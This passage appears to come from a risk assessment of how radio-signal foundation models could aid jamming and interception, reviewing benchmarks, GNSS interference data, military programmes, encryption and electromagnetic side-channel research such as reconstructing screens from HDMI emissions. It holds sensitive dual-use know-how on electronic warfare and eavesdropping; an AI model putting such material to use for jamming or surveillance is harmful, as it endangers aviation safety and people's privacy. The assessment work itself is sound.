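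On this evidence, adding language improves convenience more than accuracy. With Zhai and colleagues' models, a user can ask for the longest transmission in a recording without writing code. That could matter most to people who aren't trained to use conventional tools.

### An unexplained 73 per cent

Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general model for text and images, came within about five points of MERLIN and beat it on four of the ten perception tasks. Much larger general models scored between 13 and 32 per cent. The paper does not explain why the small model did better than the larger ones. It says that none of the general models were trained on the task and that all of them received the signals as text.

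Shen and colleagues most likely fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on EM-134K without saying so. Its recommendations overlap with the reference answers almost as much as MERLIN's do, which would be very surprising if it had never seen similar answers. Han and colleagues also tested a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, without radio training. It recognised only 11.6 per cent of modulations and 2.8 per cent of communication protocols. Their questions and inputs were different, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

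If Qwen3-VL-4B did have this training, most of MERLIN's advantage over general models comes from the data. After its first training stage, MERLIN scored 71.8 per cent, slightly less than Qwen3-VL-4B, so its specialised signal encoder had not yet produced a visible benefit. The second stage raised the score to 78.6 per cent in this set of tests. Further training alone accounted for 5.8 points, and matching the features and outputs of the clean-signal copy added only one more.

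*Seeing Radio* also points to the importance of data. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) lightly fine-tuned a general vision-language model on pictures of signals, without changing its design, and its accuracy on 57 kinds of modulation rose from around 10 per cent to nearly 90 per cent.

The form of the input still affects accuracy. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language models on spectrograms alone, then trained versions that also received I/Q samples through the new encoder. Modulation accuracy rose from 33.9 to 40.9 per cent in one model and from 25.6 to 44.1 per cent in the other, while detection improved by only about two percentage points. A spectrogram shows where a signal is but discards its phase, which may explain the difference. The versions with I/Q samples also had a more varied training mix, so the encoder may not account for all of the gain. PReD answered 30.2 per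 cent of modulation questions correctly from the spectrogram alone and 72.0 per cent from all four pictures.

A team with EM-134K and an ordinary open-weight model could therefore probably get most of the way to MERLIN's perception scores. Holding back the training code is unlikely to prevent this.

### General models from late 2026

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were already old when MERLIN appeared. In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested four newer general models, their own model for long recordings (LEMMO), and a version of MERLIN that they had retrained. The first column of results shows average accuracy on EM-Bench's perception tasks. The second comes from a new test in which models name a modulation, type of interference, drone or wireless technology without lettered options to choose from.

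| Model | EM-Bench perception | Short written answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 16.8% | 2.9% |
| MERLIN, retrained | 43.5% | 55.7% |
| LEMMO | 59.3% | 70.1% |

All four general models did worse on EM-Bench than random guessing would. GPT-6 Luna got none of the 300 modulation questions right, so its score probably reflects many refusals, "unable to answer" choices or answers in the wrong format, which the results do not separate from real mistakes. General models do have some ability with radio data. On one task, finding the part of a recording that contains interference, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash scored about 56 per cent, roughly ten points more than LEMMO.

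The comparison also leaves out the strongest general models. It includes no Claude model, and three of its four general models are "Flash" versions, a name usually given to faster, cheaper models. No one appears to have published a test of the best general models of late 2026 on either benchmark.

These papers also do not report letting a general model write and run its own signal-processing code. Such code routinely counts pulses and measures bandwidth, so a model that can use it might do far better than one that has to read thousands of numbers in a prompt. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that general models provide no uplift.

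LEMMO's lead over MERLIN is also uncertain. LEMMO scored 59.3 per cent on the perception tasks and Li and colleagues' retrained MERLIN scored 43.5 per cent, but Shen and colleagues reported 78.3 per cent for MERLIN. Li and colleagues did not publish an EM-Bench score for the released MERLIN. In their version, they froze the language model's original parameters and trained a small set of added ones, which may explain some of the gap between the two MERLIN scores. Until someone runs the released weights on the same questions, an assessor should treat the 78.3 per cent as unconfirmed.

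They did test the released model's general knowledge, using MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. Radio training had lowered its score from 57.4 to 30.0 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The released model may therefore not suit a user who wants both MERLIN's reading of signals and a chatbot's broad knowledge. This loss is avoidable, because the retrained version scored 57.6 per cent. Han and colleagues avoided a similar loss in PReD by mixing ordinary images into its final training stage, which lowered its score on radio tasks by about one point.

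MERLIN is also limited to very short recordings of at most 1,024 I/Q samples, which last about 51 microseconds at the dataset's sampling rate. LEMMO accepts up to eight million samples. When Li and colleagues increased LEMMO's input from about 4,000 to four million samples of the same recordings, its score for facts such as modulation type rose from 42 to 68 out of 100.

### What word overlap measures

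Shen and colleagues scored MERLIN's recommendations with ROUGE-L and BLEU, which were designed for summaries and translations. Both compare an answer with a reference text word by word. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, the answer $m$ words and the reference $n$ words, the score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

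BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises answers that are too short.

ROUGE-L and BLEU measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, so they can score a wrong answer above a right one. If the reference is "the signal is present in the upper channel", the wrong answer "the signal is absent in the upper channel" matches seven of its eight words and scores 0.88 on ROUGE-L and 0.50 on BLEU. The correct answer "upper band occupied" scores 0.18 on ROUGE-L and zero on BLEU. MERLIN's highest ROUGE-L score on any of its four recommendation tasks was 0.45.

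Li and colleagues found the same problem when they asked models to describe the signals in long recordings. On descriptions of individual signals, LEMMO and the retrained MERLIN scored 65.1 and 64.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, but only 24.1 and 19.6 on numerical facts such as times and frequencies. In one example, LEMMO described a 5G signal in nearly the same words as the reference but reported an idle network with no phones, while the reference listed three phones and a low level of traffic.

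The retrained MERLIN had an average ROUGE-L of 0.43 on the four recommendation tasks, compared with 0.39 for the original, even though it was far worse at perception. The two teams may have calculated ROUGE-L slightly differently, but a model that misreads many more signals should not give better advice about them. It is more plausible that both versions learned the style of the reference answers.

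General models had no chance to learn the expected style, and a refusal to give jamming advice would also score close to zero. Similarly low scores do not support Han and colleagues' conclusion that general models cannot produce valid counter-jamming strategies, because a sound recommendation in different words would score badly too.

Word overlap provides some information. When Han and colleagues gave PReD only one of its four pictures, its four overlap measures averaged between 0.23 and 0.36. With all four pictures, the average rose to 0.49. PReD's recommendations therefore depend at least partly on the signal, and better input brings them closer to the reference answer. However, the reference answer might itself be poor advice.

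A language model drafted EM-Bench's questions and answers from templates, and experts then checked them for accuracy, clarity and logic. Neither team reports trying any recommendation on a radio link, even a simulated one, so the scores don't measure whether following the advice would disrupt or protect a link. That information is needed to judge the risk of real jamming.

### Mostly simulated signals

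Shen and colleagues drew MERLIN's data from a pool of 35.9 million signals. They list 588,000 of these, or about 1.6 per cent, as real-world, all in the modulation subset. Every signal in the subsets for recognising interference and recommending a response came from a simulator.

Real-world signals make up a larger share of the questions than of the pool. Li and colleagues count 9,996 modulation questions, which use real-world signals, among the 134,107 training examples, or about 7 per cent, and EM-Bench has the same proportion. Modulation was also MERLIN's worst perception task, at 45.0 per cent. The task may just be hard, but the much higher scores on the other nine tasks come from simulated signals and may not carry over to real receivers.

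EM-134K and EM-Bench also come from the same pool of generated questions and answers, so familiarity with the simulators may have raised MERLIN's scores.

PReD's developers trained it on RadioML 2016.10a and tested it on RadioML 2016.04c, a dataset from the same series with different channel conditions. It answered 66.0 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, but the shift between the two datasets is modest, so this is a limited test of how it handles unfamiliar data. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their own model's performance on unknown signals and in new settings remains unverified.

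### Clark's reading of MERLIN

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, covered MERLIN in issue 450 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, in March 2026. He stressed that China's National University of Defense Technology was involved in the work. In his view, MERLIN shows how easily developers can make a capable specialist model once they have a good dataset and a language model to build on. He predicts that AI systems will come to dominate electronic warfare and act faster than people can react.

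The first point is well supported. MERLIN's team used a single server, and Li and colleagues trained their own version from public data. The prediction about warfare goes well beyond the published results, because EM-Bench measures neither reaction speed nor the effect of a recommendation. Clark also credits MERLIN with the top score on every recommendation task, but Qwen3-VL-4B scored slightly higher on protecting radar from jamming.

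Clark cautions that much of electronic warfare is classified or deliberately obscure, so outsiders can't readily compare MERLIN with the systems that armed forces already use. This makes it hard to estimate uplift for a military user, who may already have better tools. Uplift is easier to estimate for users without access to military systems, because their alternatives are mostly public and an evaluator can test MERLIN against them.

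## How much such models could help jamming

People already jam radio signals on a very large scale without foundation models. Satellite navigation is the best-documented case, because aircraft depend on it and record when they lose it.

### Interference without foundation models

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects flight data from more than 300 operators. According to its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), these operators' aircraft lost the GPS signal about 1.5 million times in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate doubled from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025.

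In the airspace of six countries around the Baltic Sea, the share of flights affected by interference rose from about 7.5 per cent in May 2024 to 27.4 per cent, or 41,282 flights, in April 2025. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, published this evidence from the six countries in *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025).

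These figures measure different things. A recorded loss can come from faulty equipment or a solar storm as well as from jamming. Crew reports are more specific. IATA (2026) found that from 2023 to 2025, reports of jamming rose by 67 per cent and reports of spoofing, in which false signals make a receiver calculate the wrong position, rose by 193 per cent.

But crews report only a small part of what happens. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) gives 0.77 reported events per 1,000 flights from January 2023 to September 2024, when aircraft recorded between 40 and 56 signal losses per 1,000 flights. Other causes of signal loss may explain some of the gap. For spoofing, RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports an industry belief that the true number of incidents is 50 times the reported number. A rise in reports may therefore partly reflect better reporting by crews.

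Most of the deliberate interference comes from states. IATA names military forces as the most significant source for civil aviation. Measurements in the Baltic region traced the interfering signals to Russian territory, and the radio regulations board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) noted that Russia was interfering deliberately to protect its own infrastructure. By March 2026 the three Baltic states were also reporting more interference with mobile phone networks, according to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*.

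Foundation models cannot explain the early growth in GPS loss. The rate rose by 42 per cent between 2021 and 2023, and the models in the survey by Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues date from 2024 or later. The rate jumped again in 2024, when only a few of the models existed, and barely changed in 2025, when many more appeared. In July 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported that jamming and spoofing were growing in severity, intensity and sophistication. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) links the problem to areas around conflicts.

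Satellite navigation, however, is unusually easy to jam. Its signals are weak when they arrive and their formats are public, so a jammer does not need a model to recognise them. The figures show how much harm is possible without a model, but they are weak evidence about links with unfamiliar signals, where recognition could matter more.

### What recognition can and cannot supply

The most plausible gain is a faster response to new signals. During the Cold War, updating military equipment to counter a new signal could take weeks to months, partly because crews had to send the signal back first (Breaking Defense, 2025). A pretrained model that learns from a few labelled recordings might shorten the time people spend identifying the signal.

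How much this helps depends on the rest of the process. If recognition takes up a fraction $p$ of the total time and a model makes it $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose an update takes 30 days and recognising the signal accounts for six of them. A model that recognised the signal instantly would only cut the total to 24 days, making the update 1.25 times as fast, because engineers would still have to develop, test and install a response. The gain is much larger if the equipment can do all of this by itself, and several militaries are now trying to build such equipment.

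Better recognition could also make jamming more selective. A force that can tell signals apart could in principle disrupt fewer of them, which would spare its own radios and those of bystanders. The complaints from the Baltic states show how much indiscriminate interference harms civilians. Selectivity could still increase total jamming, because some actors may currently hold back for fear of disrupting their own side.

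A model could reduce the number of recordings analysts have to sort through. If it handled 10,000 recordings a day and passed 5 per cent to analysts, they would have 500 to examine. But if it mislabelled 2 per cent of the other 9,500, 190 errors would go unchecked, so how much the model helps depends on its accuracy under field conditions.

A recognition model does not supply a transmitter, the power to run it, a position within range or access to a guarded area. It also does not protect the person who transmits. "Once you emit, you are a target," Laurence Mixon, a senior civilian in US Army electronic warfare, told reporters. Skill at recognizing signals was evidently not enough to get the Army's long-awaited long-range jammers into service. The Army has far better signal analysts than almost any other potential user of these models, yet in 2025 it effectively scrapped those jammers and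 planned to start again, according to Breaking Defense's *Army will seek new airborne jammer, lightweight ground EW in 2026* (2025).

Identifying a signal also does not show whether jamming it would achieve anything, because the people using the link may have another way to communicate.

### The American move away from fixed libraries

The US Air Force has traditionally relied on libraries of known threats. Specialists compile intelligence on enemy radars and jammers and use it to configure the equipment on aircraft. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a study for the Air Force, examines what it would take to update that equipment in flight and almost in real time. The eventual goal is "cognitive electronic warfare", in which machine learning lets an aircraft's systems adapt to unfamiliar threats. RAND also sees a continuing role for the specialists' organisation,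 so adaptive systems would probably supplement the libraries before replacing them.

The Air Force is still some way from this goal. It plans to compare possible approaches and aims to have a formal acquisition programme by fiscal year 2028, according to a budget entry reproduced in HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare*. The largest item in the entry pays for a standard way to move new electronic attack software, including software for jamming, from laboratories into operational systems. The Air Force apparently expects installing such software to be a large part of the problem.

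Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a contractor that works on these systems, describes learning directly from raw signals as far less developed than other approaches and highly sensitive to changes in environment and hardware in *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*. This assessment is credible because SwRI would benefit from giving the opposite impression. Academic researchers found the same sensitivity when they tested fingerprinting models on signals from a new day or receiver.

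The trade press is more enthusiastic. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) describes AI as "revolutionizing" the field and adaptive systems as outpacing human decisions. Better models would not fix slow procurement, though, and National Defense University's *Electromagnetic Warfare* (2025) warns that American superiority is eroding because policy, industry and procurement have not kept up with China and Russia.

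### Li Fukai's paper

In April 2026 a team led by Li Fukai, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, published a paper on combining AI with the physics of radio waves. The researchers argue that this could help China win a "new form of war" with faster and more resilient communications and radar (Chen, *'New form of war'*, South China Morning Post).

Most of the results in the article, which The Star reprinted, concern links that survive interference. In experiments at the National University of Defense Technology, which also contributed to MERLIN and PReD, errors under strong jamming fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If these are errors per bit and occur independently, a 100-bit message with no error correction would arrive intact 37 per cent of the time at the higher error rate and 99 per cent at the lower. The article does not describe the experimental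 conditions.

The American and Chinese claims are at very different stages:

| Work | Stage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive electronic warfare for the US Air Force | Proposal, with options under study | HigherGov |
| A Chinese network that learns and reconfigures itself | Vision | The Star |
| Wireless links over 5,000 km without satellites | Possible future use | The Star |
| Modelling radio waves where air meets seawater | Simulation | The Star |
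| Fewer errors under strong jamming | Experiment | The Star |
| Data rates over 25 per cent higher for some 5G users | Field test | The Star |
| Devices on US ships and aircraft that monitor radio conditions | Fielded, according to Li's team | The Star |

None of the entries in this list shows that AI has made jamming more effective. The only fielded equipment measures the radio environment, and the strongest experimental result is in protecting a link. However, both countries keep much of their work secret, so the published record may lag well behind what they can do.

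Published claims may overstate how much such models could help jamming. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) reviewed how China's armed forces use generative AI for intelligence. She warned that those who develop or sell such tools "likely have an incentive to exaggerate" how well the tools work and to play down their faults. Her warning was about intelligence software, but the incentive is much the same for jamming, and it applies equally to American contractors seeking orders. Haver also found Chinese military researchers who openly discussed the technology's failures. An assessor can reasonably give more weight to measured results than to forecasts, and the most weight to measured results from people with nothing to sell.

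### Individuals, armed groups and states

These models currently give individuals almost no help in jamming satellite navigation, and probably little help in jamming other radio systems. IATA lists personal privacy devices, small jammers that people carry to avoid being located, among the possible sources of interference. These devices work without recognising any signals. EASA asks national authorities to consider measures against the sale and use of unauthorised transmitters. Such measures would do more to stop this kind of jamming than restricting a model.

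A model that answers questions in plain language could help a beginner more than a classifier would. But MERLIN's and PReD's scores measure only the wording of their advice, and a beginner would be unlikely to notice bad advice. The estimate should change if an independent test shows that beginners do better with such a model than with a search engine and ordinary software.

Armed groups are the hardest to assess because official figures do not list them separately and published research on radio foundation models does not measure what they could gain. A group that already has transmitters and competent operators but few signal analysts could, in theory, gain proportionally more than anyone else. Computing power would not limit it, but it would still need recordings of the right signals and a way to check the model on its own receivers. A modest uplift is plausible, but this is inferred from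 the models' general abilities.

States differ widely in their ability to jam signals. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Secure World Foundation, a space security research group, describes Iran as able to interfere persistently with commercial satellite signals and with ground terminals for the Starlink satellite internet service. North Korea has jammed GPS only within a limited area and has shown no ability to disrupt satellite communications. A recognition model would not extend North Korea's reach, but it might help its operators decide which signals within that reach to target.

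Major military powers probably gain the least proportionally, because they can build their own models from classified recordings, but their absolute gain could still be the largest. Suppose a state causes 40,000 disruptions a month and a model makes it 5 per cent more effective. That adds 2,000 disruptions a month, while an individual who causes ten and becomes twice as effective adds only ten. An assessor should therefore estimate the added harm as well as the percentage improvement.

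Publishing a model's weights would probably change little for these powers. It would matter more for weaker states and armed groups, which have fewer recordings and specialists.

### Whether defenders gain more

The same models can find interference, and there is plenty of demand for that. In autumn 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Federal Aviation Administration does not continuously monitor for jamming of aviation communications (summarised in Ryan, 2026, *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*). More than 44,000 passenger flights take off or land in US airspace every day, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, so even a small improvement in detection could be useful.

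But conventional detectors could fill much of the gap. The countries around the Baltic located the sources of interference with spectrum sensing, recordings and triangulation, which combines measurements from several places. A foundation model would be more useful where interference is unfamiliar or hidden among other signals, provided it does not send the authorities too many false alarms.

Finding a jammer also doesn't always stop it. ICAO's assembly condemned Russia and North Korea in October 2025, and the ITU's board was still urging Russia to stop the following March. Diplomacy resolved a case in the Middle East. After talks with Jordan and Egypt in July 2025, Israel agreed to transmit only briefly and only when there was an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, and the ITU's board later noted that no further complaints had arrived. Better detection is more useful against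 private jammers, because the police can act against the people operating them.

Experiments by Li's team suggest that models may also help links survive. Older protections matter at least as much in aviation. EASA recommends keeping ground-based navigation aids in service, and IATA's operations chief agrees. Careen points out in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that losing GPS does not suddenly leave an aircraft unable to navigate safely. It does make more work for crews and controllers, sometimes for a long time. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often took more than half an hour to recover.

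Defenders have some lasting advantages. They know what their own signals should look like, can register their equipment and can collect recordings openly, while a jammer reveals itself by transmitting. But a jammer may need to update only one system, while an airline must keep thousands of certified receivers working and would need years to replace them.

Each army in a war jams the other while protecting its own links, so the distinction between defender and attacker largely disappears. In *Electromagnetic warfare on the current and future battlefield*, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) expects new technology to improve both the detection of emissions and the disruption of communications. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes in *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026) that electronic warfare disrupts drones and also drives innovation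 in them. An advantage may therefore last only until the other side adapts.

A fair comparison would measure the share of messages that get through when neither side has the model, when only one side has it and when both do. Suppose 80 per cent get through without the model, 60 per cent when only the jammer has it and 78 per cent when both do. A test of the jammer alone would show a drop of 20 percentage points, but open release to both sides would cause a drop of only two. With different numbers, release could favour the defender. No one appears to have published such a comparison for a radio foundation model.

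For now, the case that these models help defenders more than jammers is stronger in civil aviation than in war. Aviation authorities could use signal recognition to help fill a gap in their monitoring, while people who jam satellite navigation gain almost nothing from it. In war, the evidence favours neither jammers nor defenders. The civilian balance could shift towards jammers if cheap transmitters came with reliable recognition of unfamiliar signals built in, because buyers would not have to obtain a model or know how to use one.

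## How much such models could help interception

Eavesdropping is harder to detect than jamming because an eavesdropper only has to receive signals, while a jammer has to transmit them. *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?* (Mansour Bahar, Alayón Glazunov and Duvignau, 2025) reviews 44 studies of mobile and other wireless networks and describes such attacks as practically impossible for victims to detect. Interception therefore has no equivalent of the airlines' counts of lost GPS signals, and outsiders cannot measure whether a new model has increased it. Assessors have to judge the risk from what the models can do at each stage of interception.

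### Four stages

| Stage | What the eavesdropper obtains | What published radio foundation models do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a signal | When, on which frequency and in what format someone is transmitting | Many address this |
| Recovering its bits | The transmitted ones and zeros, with some errors | At least one attempts demodulation |
| Reading its content | Words, pictures or commands | Nothing, if the link is well encrypted |
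| Learning from its pattern | Who is active, when, and perhaps what they are doing | Little so far, though narrow models do it |

An eavesdropper can skip some of the four stages. Someone who only wants to know when a headquarters is busy can go straight from finding its signals to studying their pattern.

The gap in the last row is partly due to how researchers divide the subject. Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues surveyed models of the radio signal, and they cite a separate review of foundation models for network traffic, which learn from data packets.

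### What encryption hides

Recovering the bits of an encrypted message gives the eavesdropper an accurate copy of something unreadable. In the simplest kind of cipher, the sender combines each bit of the message $m$ with a bit of the key $k$:

$$c = m \oplus k$$

Each message bit is combined with a key bit, giving 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. The message 1011 with the key 0110 becomes 1101, which a perfect receiver recovers. But the message 0100 with the key 1001 also becomes 1101, and every other four-bit message has a key that produces the same result. If the key is random, as long as the message and never reused, the recovered bits give no evidence about which four-bit message was sent.

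Practical systems stretch a short secret key into a long one, so in principle someone could try every short key. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ values, and testing a trillion of them a second would take around $10^{19}$ years. Giving a radio model better features or more training data does not shorten that search.

Some modern links are not well encrypted. The 5G standards require equipment to support encryption of users' data, but according to Mansour Bahar and colleagues, the operator decides whether to switch it on. Some 5G networks also still rely on 4G for their control messages. An assessor therefore can't assume that a link is protected just because a phone displays "5G".

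Other links have no encryption. Aircraft and ships broadcast their positions so that others can avoid them, and demodulating a signal from an old analogue voice radio recovers the speech. These links are easy to intercept with an ordinary receiver for the format, so a foundation model adds almost nothing.

A model could help more with an unencrypted link whose format is unknown, but training data for these signals is scarce. Luo and colleagues note that the protocols of signals recorded without the sender's cooperation are generally not public and are sometimes encrypted.

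### Separating and cleaning up signals

EMind, the model Luo and colleagues pretrained by hiding parts of recordings, comes closest to the second stage. They fine-tuned it to separate two overlapping radar signals, which an eavesdropper in a crowded band would also want to do. All the signals came from a simulator, at an SNR of 12 dB, and the published scores cover 100 test examples.

One of those scores compares the true signal $s$ with the model's version $\hat{s}$, after scaling $s$ by whatever factor $\alpha$ gives the best match:

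$$\mathrm{SI\text{-}SDR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert \alpha s\rVert^2}{\lVert \alpha s-\hat{s}\rVert^2}$$

EMind scored −3.85 dB, so the error in its output was about 2.4 times as strong as the correct part. On a related measure it scored 5.74 dB, which would make the correct part nearly four times as strong as the error. The second score is probably higher because that measure does not penalize distortions that a simple filter could undo.

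Radar signals carry no message, so the experiment provides little evidence about recovering bits. If the error behaved like random noise and a receiver had one I/Q sample for each transmitted QPSK point, an output at −3.85 dB would give about one wrong bit in four before error correction. Luo and colleagues also trained EMind to remove noise from simulated signals, but they show only one example and give no error rate. Pretraining seemed to help separate signals, since a network trained from scratch failed on the separation example they show, but they didn't compare EMind with a conventional separation method.

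### Which app is the phone running?

Encryption hides what a message says, but usually doesn't hide when someone sent it or roughly how long it was. A streamed film arrives in large bursts, while a phone call sends a little data steadily in both directions. These patterns were easy to exploit on 4G networks because the control messages that tell each phone when and how much to transmit are unencrypted. 5G scrambles these messages. In *Scalable and Robust Mobile Activity Fingerprinting via Over-the-Air Control Channel*, Yoon and Hong (2024) could capture only 5 to 10 per cent of them on private test networks, but report that a small neural network could still tell eight video, music and calling apps apart, with one model of phone running one app at a time.

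*Robust and Precise Application Fingerprinting on 5G Physical Uplink Channel* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes Crosshair, a system that identifies the app a phone is using without relying on control messages. It uses only the outline of the phone's own transmissions and decodes nothing. On a 5G testbed with commercial phones, it identified the right app more than 90 per cent of the time under a range of channel conditions.

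Crosshair has to be near the phone, in a place its owner often uses, and it loses the signal if the owner moves away. The researchers checked on two commercial base stations that phones behave as the method assumes, but they measured the accuracy on their own testbed. The system identifies an app but doesn't reveal what anyone typed into it.

Knowing which app someone uses can be enough to harm them. Mansour Bahar and colleagues give the example of a criminal who detects a job-hunting app and sends its user a fake offer. They also warn that classifiers trained on one make of device tend to do badly on others. Broad pretraining might reduce that weakness, but neither Crosshair nor Yoon and Hong's network is a radio foundation model, so the size of any gain is unknown.

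### Reading a screen from its cable

Electronic equipment also emits unintended radio waves. In the 1980s, Wim van Eck publicly showed that someone with a receiver could use these emissions to reproduce the picture on a monitor. The problem is often known by the codename TEMPEST. Encrypting network traffic doesn't prevent it, because the screen still has to display readable text.

In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to reconstruct a screen's image from the emissions of its HDMI cable, which are harder to interpret than those from older analogue cables. They ran text-recognition software on the original and reconstructed images and counted the characters that differed. The results on real recordings were as follows:

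| Method | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| Earlier open-source software | 92.2% |
| Network trained on simulated signals only | 49.4% |
| Network trained on real recordings only | 35.3% |
| Network trained on simulated signals, then real recordings | 29.8% |

The last method is a small version of pretraining and fine-tuning. With a tenth of the real training recordings, it had an error rate of 35.0 per cent, about the same as the network trained on all of them without simulation. The model is narrow, but this is direct evidence that training on simulated data first can reduce the number of real recordings an eavesdropper needs.

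At an error rate of 35.3 per cent, a ten-character password would come through intact about 1.3 per cent of the time if errors were independent. Errors matter much less in ordinary prose, where Fernández and colleagues expect a human reader to work out most of the garbled words.

The network was also less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. In one example with an unfamiliar screen resolution and a different receiver setting, it got half the characters wrong. Unfamiliar fonts raised the error rate on simulated signals from about 30 to 48.7 per cent, although brief retraining lowered it again. The eavesdropper has to be close, for instance on the other side of a wall, or leave equipment near the cable. In one test, adding faint noise to the displayed image made most of the intercepted text illegible, and in another, a shaded background made the network fail completely.

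Later work extends the idea to other equipment. *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (2025) studies keyboards and notes that the EU and NATO already have rules to protect confidential information from such leaks. *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* (2026) imitated the screen of a Brazilian voting machine on an ordinary monitor, without official hardware, and picked up a distinctive signature through a wall. Recognising that signature falls far short of reading a vote. *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?* (2026) continues this work with scenarios and recommendations for polling stations.

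### Sorting recordings for scarce analysts

Radio foundation models are most likely to help interception by picking out the recordings worth attention, a less dramatic use than reading screens. A receiver that covers 1 GHz of spectrum at once produces at least a billion I/Q samples a second. Each sample contains two numbers, so at two bytes per number the receiver produces about 346 terabytes a day, far more than any team of analysts could look through. A model that selected recordings for them could make the same team much more productive without decoding anything.

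Suppose a share $\pi$ of recordings is relevant, and a model flags a share $r$ of the relevant ones and a share $f$ of the rest. If analysts have time for $C$ recordings and the model flags more than that, the number of relevant ones they see is on average

$$R = C \cdot \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose analysts have 10,000 recordings, of which 100 are relevant, and time to review 200. If they chose at random, they would find about two relevant recordings. A model that flags 80 per cent of the relevant recordings and 3 per cent of the others would flag 377, and if the analysts reviewed 200 of those at random, they would find about 42 relevant ones.

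That is a 21-fold gain over using no filter, but analysts already have filters. If an older filter flags 60 per cent of the relevant recordings and 5 per cent of the others, it gets them to about 22, so the new model roughly doubles that. False alarms matter most in this example. Halving the model's false-alarm rate would raise the 42 to 70, while flagging every relevant recording would raise it only to 50. An assessor who sees only a model's accuracy on known signals can't estimate the gain over existing filters. A sorter trained on known signals may also discard the unfamiliar signal that an analyst would most want to see.

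Chinese military researchers Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give an example of automated sorting in *Information feature association analysis based on historical data of off-line electronic countermeasure*. They grouped stored reconnaissance records by similarity and looked for regular times of activity and transmitters that tend to appear together. They report a fit of 0.825 for the timing patterns and call the work a basis for further research.

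This is probably the research behind a newspaper story that sounded more alarming. Chen reported in *China’s military AI detects secret radar links* that an AI system had found signs of "tactical coordination" among military radars in the South China Sea, Guam, the Marshall Islands and the Aleutian Islands. The story names the same journal and describes a team led by Zhou Changlin, one of the paper's co-authors.

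A simple way to look for such links is to compare how often two transmitters are active together with how often chance would produce the overlap:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

If one radar is active on 20 per cent of days and another on 10 per cent, both would be active on 2 per cent of days by chance. If both are active on 8 per cent of days, the lift is 4, meaning they coincide four times as often as expected by chance. This is a useful lead for an analyst but not proof of coordination, because both radars might be responding to the same passing aircraft, or the collectors might have recorded mainly during exercises.

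Grouping records and counting overlaps are old techniques that don't require a foundation model. A pretrained model could improve the records they use, for example by labelling weak signals more reliably or by learning a new signal type from a few examples.

China's armed forces have sought AI tools for interception. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for proposals that they issued in 2023 and 2024. One sought an AI-enabled monitoring system that could find and correlate enemy transmissions. Another sought help detecting and analysing ultra-shortwave communications through weak supervision, which means training on rough or incomplete labels. That suggests a shortage of good labels, the problem general pretraining eases best. But most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, so they are evidence of experiments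 rather than working systems.

### "Nowhere to hide"

In early 2024, South China Morning Post's *‘Nowhere to hide’* reported that a team led by Yang Kai at the Beijing Institute of Technology had achieved seamless real-time monitoring across a very wide range of frequencies. According to Yang, conventional systems can analyse only 40 to 160 MHz at a time. The article credits new chips, which split the data into smaller streams, and AI that identifies a signal's modulation and whether its source is friendly or civilian.

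Analysing a wide band all at once would help interception. A receiver that handles 160 MHz at a time needs 25 steps to scan 4 GHz, so it observes each part only 4 per cent of the time and will miss most very short transmissions.

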